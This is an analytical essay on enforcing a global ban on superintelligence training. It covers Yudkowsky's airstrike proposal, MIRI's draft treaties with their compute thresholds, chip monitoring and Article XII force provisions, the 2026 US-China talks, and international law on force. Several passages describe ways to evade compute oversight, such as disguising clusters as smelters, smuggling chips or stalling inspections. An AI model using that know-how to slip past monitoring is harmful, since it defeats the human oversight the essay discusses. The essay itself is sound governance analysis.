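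One critic asked readers to imagine that Uganda was training an AI to help cure a disease among its people. Countries that had no treaty with Uganda on the matter would order it to stop, and would bomb it if it refused. The critic thought this would be wrong even if those countries offered compensation. Yudkowsky had considered an exception for AI trained only on biology problems, without text from the internet, and not to the point where it could talk or plan. He added that he would drop the exception at once if it complicated the ban.

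A defender of the policy compared a dangerous training run to forcing other people to play Russian roulette. On this view, neither good intentions nor refusing to sign a treaty would entitle Uganda to impose a serious risk of death on everyone else. The comparison is persuasive if the risk is real and large. However, everyone can see that a revolver is loaded, while the countries threatening Uganda would be judging the danger by their own disputed forecast and carrying out the penalty themselves.

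Legally the objection succeeds, because an agreement among the attackers could not by itself make the strike lawful.

### Whether the proposal licenses violence

Other critics called the article an incitement to violence. Yudkowsky replied on March 30 that all law ultimately rests on force, and that writers who propose laws should admit it. He distinguished lawful from unlawful force, adding that lawful force is not always right. He expands on the distinction in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, writing that when a state works well, people know in advance what will make it use force against them and can avoid it, for example by paying their taxes. He argues that countries that want to enforce an AI ban should make their threat just as predictable, so that a host state can avoid an attack by closing the data center.

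Yudkowsky published that essay on April 13, 2026, during a series of attacks. Someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026), a passenger in a vehicle appeared to fire a gun toward the same property a few days later. Fortune (2026) reported that someone had fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis city councilman's home and left a note opposing data centers. The attacks led critics and leaders to question whether apocalyptic warnings about AI were making the situation more volatile.

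Yudkowsky's critics think his premises lead to violence by individuals, whether he wants it or not. If extinction is nearly certain, they argue, anything that delays it must be justified. He answers that such violence would not prevent extinction. If an attacker ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy its chips. If a researcher died, someone else would make the same discovery a few months later. A truck bomb might destroy one data center, but the others would keep running. He adds that movements that turn to violence lose public sympathy and usually fail.

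Yudkowsky's answer is consistent with the third premise. If a single project anywhere could kill everyone, attacking one of many projects achieves almost nothing, but striking the only project still violating a worldwide ban might achieve a great deal. The argument therefore does not justify private violence, although he cannot ensure that every frightened reader follows the reasoning. His description of state force is harder to accept. Governments can also attack unlawfully, and a host state can reliably avoid an attack only if it knows where the limit is, which the 2023 article did not specify.

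### Hosts with nuclear weapons

One critic reversed the roles, imagining that China's president, Xi Jinping, became convinced that AI was about to kill everyone. In this scenario, Xi gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, and threatens airstrikes on Silicon Valley if it refuses. American leaders would probably think he was bluffing and expect giving in to invite further ultimatums from China and others. They might speed up AI research and start hiding data centers where aircraft could not reach them. When the six months ended, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and AI would be no safer either way.

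Defenders responded that Yudkowsky was not proposing blackmail, because the countries enforcing the ban would want only to remove the data center, whereas a blackmailer wants concessions and may return for more. These countries would also be acting together under a treaty that applied to themselves. This would make their demand more believable, but it would not stop a nuclear-armed host from retaliating.

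Yudkowsky replies that uncertainty about the threat would be more dangerous than the threat itself. In his 2023 example, Britain, the United States and China all believe that a large Russian cluster could kill their populations, and Russia promises a nuclear response to any attack on the cluster. If Russia wrongly expects them to back down, the result could be a war that nobody intended. He therefore argues that they should announce well in advance what they will do. He says this would hold even if the cluster were harmless, because their belief would make them attack.

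In 2026 Yudkowsky applied the argument to North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. He says diplomats should tell its government that its unmonitored data center terrifies the United States and China, and that the two countries will destroy it with conventional weapons unless it closes. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because its leaders probably know that would end badly for them, but he would accept the risk.

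The reply is most convincing when the host is weak, isolated, and opposed by both the United States and China. It fails when the host is one of those two countries, which have most of the world's AI computing capacity. No group of other states could credibly threaten to bomb American data centers until the United States stopped training. Yudkowsky assumes that both countries already want the ban. The threat of airstrikes might then protect their agreement from a third country, but it would not bring them to agree, and if one of them later withdrew, the other would face the confrontation in the critic's example.

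Yudkowsky described his policy as a horrible last resort. He did not expect governments to adopt it, and he wrote that he expected everyone to die.

### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the proposal in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suggest setting the limit very low, so that nobody could own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Before any attack, the major powers would tell the country concerned that its data center frightened them, ask it not to build, and warn it of the consequences. If it went ahead, they would destroy the site through cyberattacks, sabotage or conventional strikes, even if the country threatened to use nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft treaty sets out rules for such measures.

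The proposal would apply the same ban to every developer. According to The Decoder, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest of the industry and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but he thought this made no difference and the law should treat all the companies alike. Under such a ban, a host state could not defend itself by showing that it had chosen a careful company and supervised it well, though that defense might work under a duty of due diligence.

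A reviewer for Lawfare praised the book's persuasive prose but considered its central thesis unproven, because the risk of extinction depends on three open questions. This criticism concerns the first premise of the 2023 argument. A moderate chance that the thesis is true would justify more safety research or closer supervision of labs, but an airstrike on a nuclear-armed country would require much greater confidence.

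### A different reason to bomb data centers

In September 2026, Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported on a proposal that sounds similar. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, made it in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes assumes that AGI is close or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China.

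Stokes writes that a country that had fallen behind could sabotage its rival's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". He formally recommends only that the US government run an exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He says officials would have to consider the danger of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said bombing Chinese data centers over their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness".

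Stokes and Yudkowsky would hold a host state answerable for different things. Yudkowsky wanted the United States to stop its own large training runs along with everyone else, and thought China would need to see that Washington was not seeking an advantage. Stokes also recommends talks with China about AGI, but in his scenario the United States could attack China for approaching a goal that American companies were still pursuing. China would have no common limit to comply with, and could avoid the attack only by letting the United States reach that goal first.

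## Treaty duties to prevent and disclose training

A treaty could give host states a written limit to comply with, which both Yudkowsky's 2023 article and Stokes' scenario lack. MIRI has published two drafts of one. The earlier, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares' 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues reused most of its text in the agreement they published that November. Both versions have 15 articles and nearly the same numerical limits. They differ mainly in who makes decisions, how developers get approval for training, and how much research the parties must stop.

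### An agency or a pair of governments

The book's treaty would set up an International Superintelligence Agency modeled on the organization that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. All parties would meet at least once a year, with one vote each, and a council of 15 would supervise the agency's technical staff. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the parties would elect the other ten members by region. No council member would have a veto. A simple majority could approve an inspection or confirm a new training threshold, while exemptions from the training limits would need a two-thirds majority.

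Scher and colleagues dropped the agency. Instead, the parties form a coalition under a council of the United States and China, which can act only if both agree. A Coalition Technical Body coordinates inspections and updates the technical rules. Other powerful states might join the council later. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They also expect each country to insist on using its own intelligence services to check the other's compliance. The notes to the book's treaty already acknowledge that governments might not trust an international body with so much authority, and mention a US-China arrangement as an alternative.

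The change protects the two leading hosts, the United States and China, but leaves other states more exposed. Under the book's treaty, eight members of a full council could send inspectors to a data center in Texas over American objections, but under the November draft the United States could veto the inspection. A state outside the council would have no veto over inspections, and it would lose the power every party has under the book's treaty to block amendments. In the November draft, an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees to it, so the United States and China could tighten Japan's obligations without Japan's consent. Japan could withdraw, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, disable its large chip clusters or send them somewhere the council controls.

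### The limits on training

Article I is worded almost identically in both drafts. It forbids superintelligence itself and bars each party from engaging in or permitting activities that "materially advance" toward it. This wording alone would leave a host state unsure what it must control, so Articles IV to IX specify it.

Under the proposed agreement, developers can train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling anyone outside the country. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the host state must report the run before it starts. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must not conduct the run or let anyone in its jurisdiction conduct it. Many existing models were trained with more than that. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, developers had by 2025 trained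 about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Governments have previously accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

A lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, applies to post-training, the further training that adapts or improves a model after its initial training on a very large body of data. The proposed agreement also counts any new training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had put the parameters of many of them online for anyone to download. Governments can't recall those copies, but they can try to stop anyone from making one much more capable with a large new training run.

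The drafters would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They settled on FLOP because it is fairly easy to define and measure. Chips can do more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, so a developer might argue that such operations should count for less. To prevent this, the drafts count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in a 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

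The two drafts treat runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP differently. Under the book's treaty, the host state sends the agency the training code and an estimate of the run's size, and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved, although the agency can give notice that it needs more time. Under the November draft, American and Chinese inspectors must be at the training site and approve the run in writing before it starts. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either country's inspectors can refuse. A French university training a model with 10²³ FLOP would need the signatures of American and Chinese officials. In both drafts, the international body can order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities during training. It can also exempt work it considers safe, such as training for medicine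 or self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

A host state that discovers a training run above the limits must also halt it and report it, even though this discloses the state's own failure. The duty of due diligence in general international law has no clear equivalent. The drafts differ on who learns about a state's training. The agency in the book's treaty would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, whereas the Coalition Technical Body would pass everything it received to the United States and China. Under the second arrangement, a smaller host with a promising AI company would be showing the company's code to the governments of its main competitors.

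### Chips

Inspectors can check a training run only if they know where the chips are. Under Article V, a host state must make sure that every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents is in a declared facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. One of Nvidia's 72-chip racks is over the limit. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same job, or are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than ordinary internet lines. The November draft adds a limit on the chips' total memory to prevent people from spreading an illegal run over many small clusters.

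The state has 120 days to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type and number. It must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. Broken chips count as working ones until the international body certifies their destruction. Private owners keep their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a monitored data center and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

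Inside the facilities, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared jobs to check that the results match. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training a model requires much faster connections than running a finished one. If the international body concludes that it cannot tell what the chips are doing, the chips must be switched off, so the host state bears the risk of any shortcoming in the monitoring technology. Monitoring devices built into chips could make many inspections unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these devices need another two to five years of development.

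States with chip factories would also have to let monitors follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of these chips, is a problem because it probably could not join as a state. The drafters suggest an arrangement modeled on Taiwan's relationship to the NPT. They do not count Taiwan as a party to the NPT, but Taiwan says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Parties would sell chips to one another fairly freely but normally refuse to sell them to non-parties.

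### A firm, an employee and chips in three states

Both drafts also restrict research, since a better training method can make a small run as dangerous as a large one. The book's treaty covers any improvement in methods that would make frontier models more capable or efficient, and all research into AI other than machine learning. The November draft covers only research that would materially advance progress toward superintelligence or undermine verification, and it explicitly permits work on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modeling. Both include research on better AI chips and on training a model across many scattered computers. The international body would decide which of these kinds of research the parties must prohibit and which they may allow under monitoring. Each party would also need a national agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighboring fields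 and penalizes violations.

Research is easy to split across borders. Scher and colleagues give the case of a company in one state that hires an employee in a second state, who remotely operates chips in a third. Article VIII forbids conducting, funding, supervising or hosting research on prohibited training methods, or providing chips for it. If the employee is testing such a method, the company's home state is responsible for the funding and supervision, the employee's state for the work done there, and the state with the chips for hosting it. A state's failure to meet its own duty is not excused because the other two also failed.

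The wording is slightly less clear than the drafters intend. The list of forbidden kinds of help applies to the parties themselves, and a government that knew nothing about a project has not funded or hosted it. A separate paragraph makes the parties responsible for private companies and individuals, stating that each party "prohibits and prevents" prohibited research by any entity within its jurisdiction. A tribunal would have to read the two paragraphs together to reach the drafters' result.

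The three states would also have very different chances of noticing the research. Inspectors already monitor the chips if the cluster is large enough, and the company's government can audit its accounts. The employee's government might see only someone working on a laptop at home. Reasonable steps would probably satisfy a duty of due diligence, but not this stricter duty to prevent the research. If the employee's state had never joined the agreement, it would have breached nothing, but the other two would still be responsible.

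If the employee used the chips for a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, Article IV would also apply. The state where the chips are located would have permitted a forbidden run on its territory, and the company's home state would have permitted one by a company within its jurisdiction.

### How long a forbidden run takes

The limit of 16 H100s and the limits on training depend on each other. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format, so 16 of them can do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. At that speed they reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. If the chips average only half their top speed, the times double to about 15 days and four years. Scher and colleagues assume half speed but still give 7.3 days and two years, because they assume an 8-bit format, in which an H100 is twice as fast.

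The table extends the calculation to larger clusters at full 16-bit speed. Its fourth column uses Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, and the last column shows when Scher and colleagues expect states to have registered clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4's training | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 58 days | Day 1 |
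| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 1.6 years | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 16 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 160 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 1,000 years | Year 2 |

A large data center could exceed the threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP within hours of its owner deciding to break the ban, so monitors have to be in place at the biggest sites beforehand. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could also exceed the threshold within two weeks, but it could not come close to a run of Grok 4's size in any useful time. With 2025 methods, it would be hard to exceed the threshold by a lot without a very large building. The drafters set the threshold well below the level at which they expect danger, partly to keep that margin.

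The margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, two years from now 16 H100s could do the equivalent of today's 10²⁴ FLOP run in 81 days instead of two years. After about 4.2 years, the equivalent of today's forbidden run would fit under 10²² FLOP, take about a week on 16 H100s, and would not have to be reported.

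### Finding hidden chips and secret runs

An H100 uses about 700 watts, so the chips alone need 70 megawatts in a cluster of 100,000 and seven megawatts in a cluster of 10,000. Sites that size need substations and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect serious difficulty finding those below 100. A government could also disguise a data center as another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminum smelter, so they suggest that inspectors visit every smelter.

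For smaller clusters, sales records are more useful than satellites. A few companies make nearly all AI chips, and even a secret government project has probably bought its chips from a supplier that kept records. Investigators could compare several years of sales with the registers and look for missing chips. Smuggling limits this method. The drafters estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Ten thousand H100s could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day.

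Governments would also use their own satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence. As in several Cold War arms control treaties, each party would promise not to interfere with the others' surveillance and not to hide anything from it. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort using all the information the technical body collects.

Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about a project inside a military base. Even a secret project needs researchers, electricians and cooling technicians, and some of them may fear superintelligence. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Under Article X, parties must protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, treat as void any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and offer asylum to them and their families. These protections would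 help an employee who can leave the country much more than one whose government is running the secret project and controls the border.

Any party can request a challenge inspection if there is credible evidence about a particular site. Once the council approves the request, the host state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host state has to accept the members of the inspection team, and no party has to admit more than 20 such inspections a year. A government could erase a lot of data in 24 hours, but it could hardly remove 10,000 chips from a building under surveillance.

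The weak point is how inspections are approved. Both drafts take the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The book's treaty instead requires a majority vote in favor. The November draft requires both the United States and China to agree, so either one can prevent an inspection of its own territory. Even under the convention's easier procedure, no state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years. An American veto would look suspicious, but China would then have to rely on its own intelligence instead of a finding by inspectors.

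Article V gives states 120 days to consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but according to an appendix to the November draft, finding those between 16 and 100 should take about two years. A state that kept to that schedule would be in breach for more than a year and a half.

### Objections to the drafts

Scher and colleagues anticipate several objections, including that states need not search for existing chips because new ones will soon outnumber them. They reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a stock large enough for a dangerous run stays dangerous however many monitored chips the world adds. They also argue that voluntary registration would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. They are right that a search is necessary, but it may not succeed. The table suggests that a search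 could catch a secret project at the scale of Grok 4 but could easily miss one that slightly exceeded the ban's limit.

A state might also break the agreement openly, and because both drafts leave existing chips in use, it could start training at once. If the parties instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need ten years or more to rebuild them. The drafters accepted the shorter warning to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on the other parties' willingness to act against a violator.

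Improvements in training methods are a more serious difficulty. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can lower the thresholds immediately and keep them lowered for up to 30 days without the council's approval. But if methods keep improving threefold a year, the limits will eventually reach ordinary home computers. The drafters doubt that states could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also be sudden. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2.

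They propose restricting the research itself. They call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no alternative, because limiting computation alone would let AI keep improving through better methods. They cite US nuclear weapons law, which makes certain information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that rule is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech, because the government dropped the main case in 1979. An American government that signed the agreement could expect the same challenge over AI papers.

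The argument for restricting some research is sound if one accepts the treaty's goal, but this restriction would be the hardest part of the treaty for states to verify. The drafters admit that a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing AI systems were capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer by doing research, but AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading labs. A host state could keep every training run below the limits while finished models in its data centers developed better training methods. Inspectors would then need to know what the models were working on, which the drafters expect to be much harder than detecting training and perhaps impossible.

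The drafts also give governments new reasons to watch people. They provide for interviews with AI researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some organizations. The book's treaty included monitoring researchers' "whereabouts", a word Scher and colleagues left out. They accept that a government could abuse these powers but think the current course is more dangerous for freedom, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps as few as one to ten people, could hold power permanently. They propose narrow powers, international controls and transparency as safeguards. Their reply depends on superintelligence being likely soon and someone being able to control it. It also does little for researchers in an authoritarian state, whose own government may sit in on their interviews.

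### The staged path and the US-China talks of 2026

Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign. MIRI replies in its summary that people often say this about a policy until the situation suddenly changes, perhaps because of a near miss, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once, and the November draft describes how they might adopt it in stages.

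The path would begin with a joint declaration in which the American and Chinese leaders rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use it for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries would start tracking chips and share limited data about them. Next, they would set up secure communication channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and the location and capacity of their data centers, and notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after these steps. The full agreement would come in the fourth stage.

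In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese government's version of the announcement says "AI". The name therefore does not show that the two sides discussed superintelligence in the drafters' sense. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also noted that the leaders had finished without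 a formal AI agreement.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders still disagreed about regulation. Trump warned that global regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

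Some of this resembles the early stages of the drafters' path. The incident channel is close to the communication channels in their second stage, and the understanding on military decisions rules out one use of AI, as their first stage would. That understanding extends one from 2024 about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. But a rule about who makes military decisions does not limit what a company may train, and an incident channel is mainly useful once something has gone wrong. The September announcement does not define an incident or require either government to report one.

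The announcements contain no promise about cyberattacks on infrastructure, no training threshold, and no plan to track chips or test verification. Neither country has promised to tell the other about a large training run before it starts, to list its data centers, or to let foreign inspectors into one.

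## Protective actions and the law on using force

Articles XI and XII of the MIRI drafts set out what other states may do when they suspect a host state of breaking its duties. Article XI provides a procedure for settling disputes, and Article XII allows parties to stop a project themselves, by bombing it if necessary. The wording of these articles is almost identical in the book's treaty and the November draft, but different councils make the rulings.

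### From a complaint to a ruling

Any party can start the procedure by sending its concern to the host state, with copies to the council and the head of the technical staff. The party needs no proof, because Article XI covers "ambiguous situations" as well as possible violations. The host state must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, allows ten days. Scher and colleagues think even five may be too many, given how quickly AI advances.

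At full speed, about 7,800 H100s would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 36 hours, and about 2,300 would pass it in five days. A government could therefore stall long enough for a run slightly over the limit to finish before its explanation was due, but not long enough for a run of Grok 4's size.

If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining party can ask the council for a challenge inspection. The council can share what it knows, have the technical staff collect documents, and hold closed sessions with experts. If it finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring or restrictions, make the host state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend action under Article XII. The drafters add that it could take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's council can.

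The book treaty's council has 15 members and a quorum of ten, so six votes could be enough to rule against the United States. Under the November draft, a ruling against the United States or China would require that country's own vote.

### What Article XII allows

Under Article XII, a party may act alone, without waiting for a ruling, once there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence. The drafters hope the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade parties to wait, but they admit that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

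Neither version of the article defines credible evidence. Both drafts presume that an unauthorized run above their limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the acting party needs evidence only of the run, not of its purpose. The presumption does not cover a hidden cluster that has trained nothing, so a party would need some evidence of the owner's plans to attack one. Yudkowsky's 2023 article treated building a cluster as sufficient reason to attack it.

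Sanctions normally come before stronger measures, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware. Article XII lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council as first steps, but parties may skip them in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Since a large data center can pass the training limit within hours, a party could describe nearly any violation as time-sensitive.

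Any such measure has to be necessary and proportionate. Necessity imposes some restraint, since a party may not bomb the building if cutting a power line would stop the run. Proportionality restrains a party much less when the feared harm is the death of everyone. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so a strike that killed 200 technicians could count as proportionate on very weak evidence.

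Parties must also limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war are stricter and apply whatever the treaty says. They forbid attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and attacks that fail to distinguish civilian from military targets. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) warns that strikes on data centers risk being indiscriminate, since civilians rely daily on the same infrastructure that armed forces use for AI.

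When the action begins, or as soon as security permits, the acting party must publish a statement giving the action's purpose, the activities and assets it targets, and the conditions for ending it. The action must end when the international body certifies that the activities have ceased, when the host has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips, or when the acting party decides that the threat has abated. The party may not use the action to take territory, change a government, extract resources or pursue wider military aims. The article bans annexation and permanent occupation but does not mention temporary occupation.

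All parties, including a host state that has joined, promise not to treat a "measured" action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. The council reviews each action and can penalize a party that acted unnecessarily, disproportionately or against the wrong target. In the book's treaty, the council also reports its review to all the parties, but Scher and colleagues dropped this step. Under their draft, the council could condemn an American strike only if the United States voted to do so. The United States could probably also veto a finding by the technical body that the danger had passed.

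Article XII is meant to stop projects and does not punish the states that host them. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, wants countries to agree publicly to punish a defector by more than it stood to gain. Suppose a state would gain 100 units from cheating and has an even chance of escaping detection. If being caught only means losing the gain, cheating is still worth 50 units on average. To make cheating a loss on average, other states would need to add a penalty of more than 100 units. They could do that through long sanctions but hardly through force, because self-defense and countermeasures both exclude punishment.

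### One case with two kinds of host

Suppose a company in state A has put 10,000 H100s in a former aluminum smelter and started a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, which would take about 12 days at full speed. A technician who has left the country gives state B photographs and part of the training code.

If A is a party, it has broken several promises. It had to register the chips and prevent any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit this run passes after 28 hours. B sends its complaint on the first day. On the fifth day, A replies that the building is used only to make aluminum. The council approves an inspection, but A refuses to admit the inspectors. The council then orders A to give up the chips. On the ninth day, B destroys them with missiles, without waiting for sanctions to work.

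The legal basis for the steps before the missiles is mainly A's signature, which obliged A to answer B, admit the inspectors and obey the order. A's breach also entitles B to take countermeasures. B could use a cyber operation to freeze the training run temporarily, even if that would otherwise be unlawful interference in A's affairs. Countermeasures may not include force, so B would have to justify the missiles by arguing that A consented to such attacks in advance when it accepted Article XII.

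If A never joined, the treaty does not limit what it may build or train. Article XI applies only between parties, so A owes B no reply. The council may ask a non-party for information, but A can ignore the request and keep inspectors out. The wording of Article XII also fits non-parties badly, because it refers to activities "in violation of" the treaty's articles, which a non-party cannot violate. The phrase is presumably meant to cover activities that would be violations if A were a party.

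B can still refuse to sell A chips or issue visas to its officials, unless some other agreement forbids that. B cannot justify a cyberattack as a countermeasure unless A has breached another duty, such as due diligence. A has not consented to the missile strike. The other parties have promised not to retaliate, but A has made no such promise, and if the strike is unlawful, A may defend itself and ask its allies for help. An ally that had joined the treaty might have made conflicting promises to defend A and not to treat B's strike as a justification for force.

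### The ban on force and its exceptions

*Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 19, 2026 blog post by Future of Citizenship, discusses how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. The title plays on the Latin maxim that agreements must be kept. An agreement binds only the states that made it, so the legality of using force against a non-party depends mainly on the UN Charter.

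Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or independence. According to The National (2026), the Charter's drafters took the right to use force away from individual states and gave it to the Security Council. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024). The state concerned may consent, the Security Council may authorize force under Chapter VII of the Charter, or a state may defend itself against an actual or imminent armed attack.

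Corn and Jensen examine whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development. They consider it "extremely unlikely" that this development amounts to an imminent armed attack or a use of force, which rules out self-defense. They think the United States might still lawfully corrupt the data Chinese developers use for training, because most cyber operations fall below the level of force. Some of the cyber measures in Article XII may therefore need none of the three exceptions, even against a non-party. An operation that physically wrecked equipment, as Stuxnet did in Iran, would be harder to justify.

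A cyber operation can fall below the level of force and still break the rule against intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another in matters that the other is free to decide. According to the Lieber Institute article, whether an operation is coercive depends mainly on what the attacker intends. Corrupting data might be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions, but each case needs its own analysis. The public statement in Article XII would hurt the acting party's case, because announcing what the host must do to end the sabotage is good evidence of coercion.

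### How imminent the danger must be

Article XII bases its case for force on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, adding that the speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive" action. The text of Article 51 covers a state that suffers an armed attack, but many governments accept that a state may also act just before one. The traditional test comes from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, insisted that the need for self-defense must be immediate and overwhelming, leaving no other means and no time to deliberate.

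Using force to stop a 12-day training run would fail that test, because B has days to deliberate and the danger would come later, when someone used the model or lost control of it. Lawyers usually call force against such distant dangers preventive, and most consider it unlawful.

Some governments read imminence more loosely. In 2017, Britain's attorney general endorsed a list of factors that includes how probable the attack is, how large it would be, and whether there will be other opportunities to stop it. This looser reading is probably the best legal argument for Article XII, because if the drafters are right about superintelligence, nobody would have another opportunity to stop it after a company had built it.

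Even on this looser reading, B would struggle to justify attacking A's run. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 bigger models, none of which was a superintelligence. The drafters' wide safety margin may be sensible in a treaty, but it makes a breach of the limits weak evidence of an imminent attack. B would have a stronger case against a much larger run that used better methods.

Self-defense also requires an armed attack. If a government built a superintelligence to conquer its rivals, that might count as one. But MIRI mainly fears a system that nobody controls, and it is hard to say whose attack that would be.

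A few scholars would relax the rules on self-defense. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, defend pre-emptive self-defense against grave threats that are not imminent, and would let AI systems authorize it. They call this a "highly provocative stance". Their paper is about who may decide to use force, not whether states may bomb AI projects, but a state that wanted to attack a data center would also benefit if threats no longer had to be imminent.

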